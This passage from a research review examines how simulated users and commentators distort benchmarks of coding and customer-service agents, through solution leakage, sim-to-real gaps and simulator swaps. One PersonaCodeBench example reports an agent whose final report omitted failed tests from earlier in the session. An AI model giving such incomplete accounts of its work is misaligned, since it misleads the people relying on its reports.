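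That conclusion is too strong, because neither test can detect a paraphrase. If the reference solution sorts a list and then compares neighbouring items, a commentator can reveal the method by advising the model to sort the list and compare neighbours, without using the marker phrase or writing any code. The phrase can also appear in a comment that reveals very little, such as the remark about division by zero, which is just as helpful without the words "unlike the ground truth code". This may be why the amount of leakage in the table is unrelated to the usefulness of the comments. GPT-4o's comments used the phrase least but helped every model most.

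In the second test, GPT-4 gained 46% as much from one comment as from the reference code, and GPT-4o gained 61% as much. These results don't rule out leakage, because a comment that disclosed half of the solution would also help less than the whole program. The test also stops after one comment, while ConvCodeWorld allows ten, so the commentator could disclose more over a full session. To measure leakage by paraphrase, someone would have to read the comments and mark which steps of the solution each one discloses.

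Other benchmarks try to prevent leaks by limiting what the simulator knows or what it can write. For vaguer hints, PAIR-BENCH withholds information from the simulator. This is safer than telling it not to reveal that information, an instruction that ELABORATION's simulated teacher did not follow. Le and colleagues don't report how many hints PAIR-BENCH's check rejected for revealing too much.

In the mathematics test by Yue and colleagues, the judge can give only four replies to a question, so each reply carries at most two bits of information, and 20 turns carry at most 40. But a single "yes" can still confirm a complete rule, as it did in the problem about turning a list of numbers into zeros.

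### A small test of realism

Han and colleagues also asked two people to rate simulated expert comments alongside real messages from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared. The raters found 55% of the simulated comments helpful, compared with 35% of the real messages. They thought 25% of the simulated comments and 30% of the real messages sounded like a human expert.

The researchers don't give the number of messages, but every percentage is a multiple of five, which would fit 20 messages from each source. If so, the raters found 11 simulated comments and 7 real messages helpful, and 5 simulated comments and 6 real messages expert-like. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The ShareGPT users also weren't necessarily experts, and they were commenting on different programs. The test therefore suggests only that the simulated comments weren't obviously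 worse than ordinary messages. If simulated comments really are more helpful than real ones, models will score higher with the simulator than with people.

### Simulated and real customers

Two studies from 2026 tested this possibility by giving the same tasks to people and simulators. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests by looking up and changing records in a database. The user has a goal, such as booking a flight from New York to Seattle, and the agent succeeds if the database contains the right changes at the end.

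Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8%, and lower with four models trained specially to imitate people. The researchers attribute the lower rates to those four models' trouble following the role-play instructions. One of the four sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

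Simulated customers made the task easier by volunteering details early and rarely getting annoyed. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.

For the second study, *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each completed four of 18 shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, the researchers had run each one five times with a simulated user. They selected three that the agent never completed, three that it completed once, and so on up to three that it completed every time, so the average success rate with the simulator was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%.

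These averages are close, but averages can hide errors that cancel out. The researchers therefore compared the results at each level of difficulty, using

calibration error = sum over levels of (share of tasks at that level × gap between success with people and success with the simulator)

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent succeeds on 80% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones when people give the feedback, and on 90% and 30% when a simulator does. Both averages are 60%, but the calibration error is 10 points.

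For American participants, the calibration error was 15.1 points. They succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had failed in all five runs with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks that had succeeded in three of the five. Part of this error comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. A task that fails five times may still succeed on the sixth try, so a second set of simulated runs would probably also have scored above zero on the hardest tasks. This less easily explains why people succeeded less often than the simulator on tasks of middling difficulty.

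Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups of people do the same tasks, which shows how much error to expect without a simulator. The calibration error between the groups was 8.1 points. With GPT-4o as the simulator it was 9.6, the lowest of the simulators in their main results, even though GPT-4o's writing style was among the least human. A simulator can therefore produce realistic success rates without writing like a person, so it is safer to check the two separately.

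Simulators also represent some people better than others. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the calibration error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. Differences in success between countries were small and not statistically significant.

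Seshadri and colleagues also found different reasons for failure when they read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user for 62.2% of the failures with people and the agent for 24.5%. With simulators, they blamed the user for 40.0% and the agent for 48.9%. A developer who relied on the simulated conversations would spend more time correcting the agent's mistakes and less on helping it deal with confused or mistaken customers.

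Telling a simulator to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the error for some of the groups it represented worst. Zhou and colleagues tested a prompt based on their own findings with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

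Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding. A simulator can also be less useful than a person in programming tests, as o1-mini was in ELABORATION's debugging experiment. A simulated programmer without the solution may be unable to identify what is wrong, whereas a simulated customer at least has a defined goal.

### Replacing one simulator with another

Researchers can test how much a score depends on the simulator, without recruiting anyone, by rerunning the benchmark with a different model as the simulator. The table shows three such tests. In each, the first score is with the simulator the researchers normally used.

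| Test | Model under test | Usual simulator | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR-BENCH, programs fixed (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.5 | 92.0 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9 | 75.0 |
| | Mistral Small 3.2 | 79.8 | 67.5 |
| Web pages, judge's score | GPT-5 mini | 58.1 | 42.2 |
| | Grok 4.1 Fast | 57.2 | 31.3 |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.5 | 30.8 |
| | Qwen3 Max | 52.6 | 30.4 |
| ConvCodeWorld, solved after one comment (%) | GPT-4o | 64.2 | 65.8 |
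| | Llama 3.1 70B | 65.1 | 62.1 |

In PAIR-BENCH, Le and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS 120B with DeepSeek V3.2 as the simulator that gives hints. All three tested models then fixed fewer programs, and the two weaker models had the largest drops. The ranking stayed the same, but a change was unlikely because the researchers had deliberately picked models of different strength. Scores obtained with different simulators are not comparable. Llama fixed fewer programs with DeepSeek's hints than Mistral Small did with hints from GPT-OSS 120B, although Llama fixed more whenever both had the same hints.

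DeepSeek was the best of the eight models at repairing the programs itself, so a lack of programming skill does not explain why its hints were worse. GPT-OSS 120B had written the reference solutions, which may have made them easier for it to explain.

The web-page scores fell much further. In this task, the simulator describes the hidden screenshot that the model must match, answers yes-or-no questions about it and scores the finished page. Yue and colleagues replaced Qwen-VL-Max with Gemini 2.5 Flash in all three roles at once, so the scores could have fallen because the pages were worse or because the new judge was stricter. The four models stayed in the same order, but GPT-5 mini's lead over Grok grew from 0.8 points to 10.9, and Grok and the other two models ended up within a point of one another. All four scores fell less with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

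On the mathematics problems, Yue and colleagues changed only the judge. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 59.6% and 69.2%, a difference of five problems, and beat the other two models tested under every judge. Kimi K2's scores ranged from 32.7% to 38.5%, overlapping with DeepSeek's, which started at 34.6%, so a comparison between those two is less reliable.

The order did change in ConvCodeWorld. Llama 3.1 70B was slightly ahead of GPT-4o when GPT-4o wrote the comments, and GPT-4o was ahead by 3.7 points when Llama wrote them. Each model did better with the other's comments than with its own. The earlier comparison of commentators shows a similar reversal. GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo with comments from either GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, but lower with comments from GPT-4o. These gaps are only a few points, so the choice of simulator can change the order of two models of similar strength,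 but usually not the order of two models that are far apart.

Changing the simulated user also affects scores when the user only has to state a request. Seshadri and colleagues ran the same agent on all 115 shopping tasks with four simulators. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could mistake a difference that large for an improvement in the agent.

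### Ranking models with people and with simulators

Both customer-service studies relied mainly on one agent, so they can't show whether people and simulators would rank several agents in the same order. Dou and colleagues could test this because their participants had talked to nine models, with about 50 conversations per model for each task. After each conversation, the participant rated the model from 1 to 10. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user in new conversations about the same problems and documents, and rate the models.

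In tutoring, a plain simulator's messages averaged 87.6 words, while participants' messages averaged 15.5. The researchers therefore also tried simulators with a profile of the participant, which GPT-4o extracted from the person's real conversation. The profile covered such things as how the person wrote and responded to suggestions. With a profile of the participant's interaction style, the simulator's messages in tutoring averaged 23.5 words.

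The table shows the rank correlation between ratings from people and ratings from simulated conversations. For the finer comparison, Dou and colleagues split each model's conversations into three groups by difficulty or document type, which gives 27 groups to rank.

| Simulator | Tutoring, 27 groups | Tutoring, 9 models | Writing, 27 groups | Writing, 9 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
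| Reasons before writing | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Reasons, with interaction style | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Reasons, with full profile | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

In tutoring, even the plain simulator ranked the nine models in nearly the same order as people did. Profiles improved the finer comparison but not the overall ranking, so more realistic messages did not reliably make a better test. The gains from profiles may also be smaller in practice, because each profile came from the same conversation that the researchers used to check the simulator. The profile therefore gave the simulator information about a person that a benchmark designer wouldn't normally have.

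In writing, every simulator's ranking of the models matched people's poorly. This may be mainly because participants gave seven of the nine models average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so small changes could reorder them. The other two, both small Phi-3 models from Microsoft, scored well below that. The simulator with a full profile also rated those two much lower, and its average ratings had an ordinary correlation of 0.93 with people's but a rank correlation of only 0.37.

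The scores were less dependable than the order. When Dou and colleagues used their best simulator to test 18 models on 50 math problems, simulated students tutored by GPT-4 Turbo reached the right answer 84% of the time. Real participants with the same tutor had done so on 65% of their problems, which were of similar difficulty. With Mistral Large 2 as the tutor, simulated students scored 64% and real ones 70%. The problems were not identical and the samples were small, but the differences went in both directions, so a designer couldn't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

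Zhou and colleagues propose a cheaper check than repeating a whole benchmark with people. Researchers would use simulators to compare many models, have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks covering each subject, and report whether the ranking and main conclusions stayed the same. For programming, people would need to comment on programs by several models, since the students in ELABORATION's debugging experiment commented only on GPT-4 Turbo's.

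## Tests built from recorded coding sessions

Most of the simulated commentators described so far respond to short, self-contained programs. Many programmers now ask a coding agent to change an existing repository, the files that make up a software project. They read what the agent has done and correct it while it works. Some publish records of these sessions, and researchers have begun to turn them into tests.

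For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a tool that logs their work with agents. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, interrupted it or objected to its work on about half of all turns, while the agent stopped to ask a question on only about 3%. These developers were early adopters who worked on public code, so other programmers may behave differently.

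### Why a recording can't simply be replayed

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) explains why researchers can't test a new agent by giving it the task from a recorded session and sending it the same user messages. In its example, the recorded agent commits a change, which saves it to the project's history, before the user has looked at it, and the user objects. If the new agent waits for approval, the objection makes no sense. The new agent may also make mistakes that the first one didn't, and the recording contains no reply to them.

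Sending every message at the start would avoid the mismatch, but the test would no longer measure how the agent responds to correction. The researchers therefore need a simulated user that adapts to the new agent and keeps the original user's goals.

### From 11,260 sessions to 109 tasks

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with 11,260 recorded sessions from four sources, including SWE-chat, and kept 109. Software first removed sessions with too few user messages, no code changes or no identifiable public repository. A language model then rejected work that the researchers couldn't reproduce locally, such as deploying a service or using private passwords. Finally, an agent restored each repository to a fixed point in its history, wrote tests and wrote instructions for a simulated user. The selection favors sessions with a clear goal and a checkable result, so the benchmark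 provides little evidence of how well models do open-ended work.

The new agent starts with the original user's first request. After each of its turns, the simulator receives a summary of what the agent did, along with the original user's goals and the conditions under which that user stepped in. It can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or ask the agent to inspect something outside the project. By default it stays silent and the agent continues. Unlike a real user, it cannot interrupt the agent during a turn or edit the files.

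Wu and colleagues report three measures:

final correctness = total weight of the goals the agent met

user correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

intent coverage = 0.7 × recall + 0.3 × precision

A language model writes the goals for each task once, with weights that add up to 1, and a judge model inspects the finished repository. A run passes if it scores at least 0.85. In a correction, the user says the work is wrong or incomplete, while in a nudge, the user only expresses doubt. New requests count as neither. Intent coverage evaluates the simulator, not the agent. Recall is the share of the original user's requests that the simulator conveyed, and precision is the share of its guidance that stayed within those requests.

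Suppose a task has goals weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent meets only the first two. It scores 0.8 and fails. If the simulator corrected the agent twice and nudged it once, user correction is 2.2. If the simulator conveyed four of the user's five requests, and seven of its ten messages stayed within those requests, intent coverage is 0.77.

### Correctness and correction in seven models

Each model attempted every task twice.

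| Model | Runs passed (%) | Average correctness | User correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 | 0.801 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 0.763 | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58 | 0.755 | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55 | 0.735 | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52 | 0.729 | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48 | 0.679 | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40 | 0.630 | 2.17 |

Wu and colleagues' results don't show that two agents with the same score can place very different burdens on a user, as they argue. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 passed equally often and needed the same amount of correction. Pass rate and user correction had a correlation of −0.92, but the best and worst models account for much of it. The four models that passed 52% to 58% of their runs all needed between 1.53 and 1.59 in correction, and the two weaker of these needed slightly less. So far, the measure mostly shows that users complain more about agents that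 make more mistakes.

The pass rates are better than they look, because even the code changes from the original sessions passed on only 73 (78%) of the 93 tasks for which the researchers could extract them. One reason is that some goals concern the process, such as explaining a fault before editing the code, and can't be checked from the finished code.

Intent coverage was between 0.68 and 0.72 for every model, so the simulator treated the agents similarly. But recall was only 0.71 to 0.74, which suggests that roughly a quarter of what the original users wanted never reached the agents. An agent may therefore have lost credit for missing a requirement it was never told about.

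### When the new agent avoids the old mistakes

Wu and colleagues' simulator was realistic enough that four people who compared its sessions with real ones couldn't reliably tell them apart. A simulator can pass that check and still respond poorly to an agent that behaves differently from the recorded one. Kim and colleagues tested for this with 89 recorded sessions. They replayed each one with an agent instructed to repeat the actions the original user had objected to, and again with the same agent instructed to avoid them. The second agent should do better on a score that takes the user's effort into account:

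adjusted success = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

Neither message count includes the opening request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals after three messages and the real user sent five, it scores 0.8 × (5 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 1.2.

With the SWE-Together simulator, the careful agent won 55.6% of comparisons, which was not significantly better than chance. In 96.1% of replays, that simulator let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. It usually had no scripted message that fit the new situation.

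Kim and colleagues' own simulator works from a list of what the user wanted, how the user judged the work and what prompted each request. With it, the careful agent won 66.3% of the comparisons. But in about half of the replays, the simulator asked for extra work that the real user never requested. It also ignores anything the original user gave no sign of caring about, so a new agent can still make a new kind of mistake without getting feedback on it.

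In a separate comparison of five models on 58 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 met 65.3% and 65.1% of the goals and needed 6.4 and 6.7 messages from the user, so similar correctness again went with similar effort. The kind of session seemed to matter more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol ranked first on the 35 tasks where no request depended on events during the session, and fourth on the 23 where some did. Each model attempted each task once, so chance may explain part of the change in rank.

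### Checklists from old conversations

Researchers can avoid the replay problem by keeping what the user wanted and giving up the live conversation, as dos Santos, Castro and colleagues (2026) did in *Conv-to-Bench*. They drew on two million public conversations between people and chatbots, sampled 1,000 that seemed to involve code, and ended up with 387 usable requests. For each request, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash merged everything the user had asked for into a single instruction and wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The model under test answers the instruction once, and a judge model marks the answer against the checklist.

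The checklists come in two versions. One uses only the merged instruction, and the other adds items from the user's reactions to the chatbot's answers. In one conversation, the user wanted a C++ program that calculates power and resistance from a voltage and a current. The items from the instruction included whether the program outputs both results. The user's feedback added two more, on whether there is a clear way to enter the voltage and a clear way to enter the current.

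To test the checklists, dos Santos and colleagues compared the checklists' ranking of models with the ranking from BigCodeBench, a benchmark that human experts helped write. BigCodeBench presents its tasks either as a short instruction or as a detailed description inside the code. With Gemini as the judge, the checklist rankings had a rank correlation of 1.000 with the short-instruction ranking and 0.943 with the detailed-description ranking, whether or not the checklists included feedback items. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, adding the feedback items helped in some comparisons and hurt in others. The researchers conclude that user feedback is noisy and that instructions alone are a more stable basis for a benchmark.

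The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Only six of the tested models had scores on the full BigCodeBench, and with six models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.943. The models' average BigCodeBench scores ranged from 23.8% to 44.6%, so even a rough test could put them in nearly the right order. Only 256 of the 2,851 checklist items came from feedback. The merged instruction already includes clarifications the user gave later in the conversation, so the version "without feedback" still contains some of the user's responses to the chatbot. No model received feedback during the test, so the result doesn't measure how well models use it.

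### Users with different expectations

A user may have good reason to reject a program that passes every test. For example, an analyst may lack permission to change a database, and a student may need an explanation of the code. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) turns such expectations into requirements that software or a judge model can check. It takes tasks from five existing benchmarks, including SWE-Together, and gives each task a user with a particular role, level of expertise and working limits. The users include a shop owner who can't install software, a manager who cares only about outcomes and a senior engineer who doesn't want introductory explanations.

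The version used for the main results has 100 tasks with 186 added requirements, one to three per task. The simulated user reveals them one at a time and gives feedback until the agent meets them. At the end, one check covers the original task and another covers the user's requirements, and the agent must pass both for a joint pass. The best result was 48%, from GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting.

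The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, passed under three conditions.

| Condition | Original task | User's requirements | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements revealed gradually | 24 | 50 | 19 |
| All requirements at the start | 26 | 51 | 20 |
| No added requirements | 45 | – | – |

The added requirements made acceptance harder and also lowered success on the original task, from 45% to 24%. When the requirements came gradually, Luna completed the original task but failed to satisfy the user on about 5 of the 100 tasks, and satisfied the user but failed the original task on about 31. Knowing the requirements from the start made almost no difference, although models in other experiments lost many points when their instructions arrived in pieces.

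The size of the drop is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues looked for tasks that Luna could solve in their original form but not with the added user, so Luna's results were likely to show a gap. Luna also played the user and judged many of the requirements. The researchers present user acceptance as a stand-in for explicit expectations and say that only real users could confirm it.

The two checks gave different results in some cases. In one, a manager had asked what a user should do in each situation and what they would see. The agent's code passed the tests, but its final summary reported only that its checks had succeeded. In another, the agent gave a first-time contributor to a project a working repair, but its report left out failed tests from earlier in the session. The reverse happened with designers. The agent met their requirements in four of the five cases with a verdict, but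 all nine of its gradable programs failed the original task.

Each task has only one user, so these cases don't show which kinds of user are hardest to satisfy. The agent met the first-time contributors' requirements in all six graded cases from one source benchmark and in none of the seven from another, so the tasks may matter more than the user's role. Measuring the effect of expertise would require giving the same task to several users.

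### What realism costs in control

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same 75 tasks, taken from existing benchmarks, with full instructions and with a simulated user who reveals the requirements gradually. The simulated user can search the agent's files and imitates the most common type of user in SWE-chat, an experienced developer who writes short messages and criticizes details. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks with full instructions and 26.7% with the simulated user. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 48.0% to 24.7%.

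Part of the drop depends on who plays the user and how. Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks when Claude Opus 4.7 played a demanding developer, and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 played that role. With a neutral user who supplied the requirements on request, it solved 29.3% and needed about half as many messages as with the demanding developer played by Opus 4.7. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that about 12% of the causes they assigned to failures were requirements that the simulator had never mentioned, so an agent's score can fall because of the simulator's mistakes.

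A designer can regain some control by fixing more of the user's behavior in advance. In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) decide which facts the user may reveal and whether the user will be clear, vague or wrong about the cause of a bug at each turn. They based these changes in manner on 20,859 real development sessions, and every agent gets the same sequence. Tests run after each turn. On 72 tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most in one turn (31.9%), but GPT-6 Astra had solved the most by the eighth (81.9%). The tasks come from project histories and older benchmarks, so the conversations are invented even though the user's manner is realistic.

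*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ColBench, a less realistic benchmark whose tasks are small and don't come from recorded sessions. In the back-end tasks, the agent receives a short description of a Python function and can ask a simulated partner about the missing details. The partner sees the reference code and explains it without writing code. Ten hidden tests determine the score. In the front-end tasks, the agent writes a web page, and the partner compares it with a reference page and describes the differences. Software measures how similar the two pages look. Both kinds of task allow ten rounds. ColBench suits training and repeated experiments because it has more than 10,000 tasks, each with a fixed target, but its simulated partner relies on a finished reference that few real users would have.

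Of these designs, SWE-Together is closest to real work, but two agents may get different messages from the user. Conv-to-Bench gives every model the same input, but only by removing the user. PersonaCodeBench keeps the requirements fixed while the wording and number of messages vary, so its scores are easier to compare than those from SWE-Together. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the requirements themselves rather than taking them from real users.

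### Whether feedback still fits the four stages

In ELABORATION, feedback belongs to comprehension, planning, coding or debugging because the test presents the stages in that order. Messages from real users rarely fit these stages so neatly. Baumann and colleagues sorted users' messages by purpose and found that 18.2% were requests to understand existing code, 12.6% concerned version control, and 12.1% each concerned writing new code and debugging. Almost a third fitted none of their specific categories. Even the requests to understand code don't match ELABORATION's comprehension stage, because the user, not the model, wants to understand something. Other messages, such as an objection to an early commit, belong to none of the four stages.

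SWE-Together classifies messages by what they do, such as correcting, nudging or adding a request, so its correction score can't show whether a fault began in the plan or the code. Raghavendra and colleagues come closer to separating the stages. Their agents save a plan, then commit each revision of the code, and a language model scores the plan and the code against the same list of goals. The best plans covered more than 80% of the goals, even though the opening request was vague. On one task, GPT-5.5's plan scored 96 out of 100 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's scored 19. Scores usually fell from the plan to the first version of the code, partly because the scoring model graded plans more leniently.

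By the end of the session, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to address more than 90% of the goals on average, but they passed the final checks on only about a fifth to a quarter of the tasks. Technical bugs made up about a third of the causes of failure, and forgotten requirements another third. Bugs belong to the coding or debugging stage, but forgotten requirements don't fit naturally into any of the four stages, because the agent received the information and lost track of it as the conversation went on.

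After a session, a researcher can sort many comments into planning and coding, but can't say how much the comments at each stage contributed. Each new request may send the agent back to the beginning, and a user who corrects the plan changes which coding mistakes are left to correct. To measure the contribution, a researcher would have to run the same session with and without the comments on the plan, and none of these benchmarks reports that comparison.
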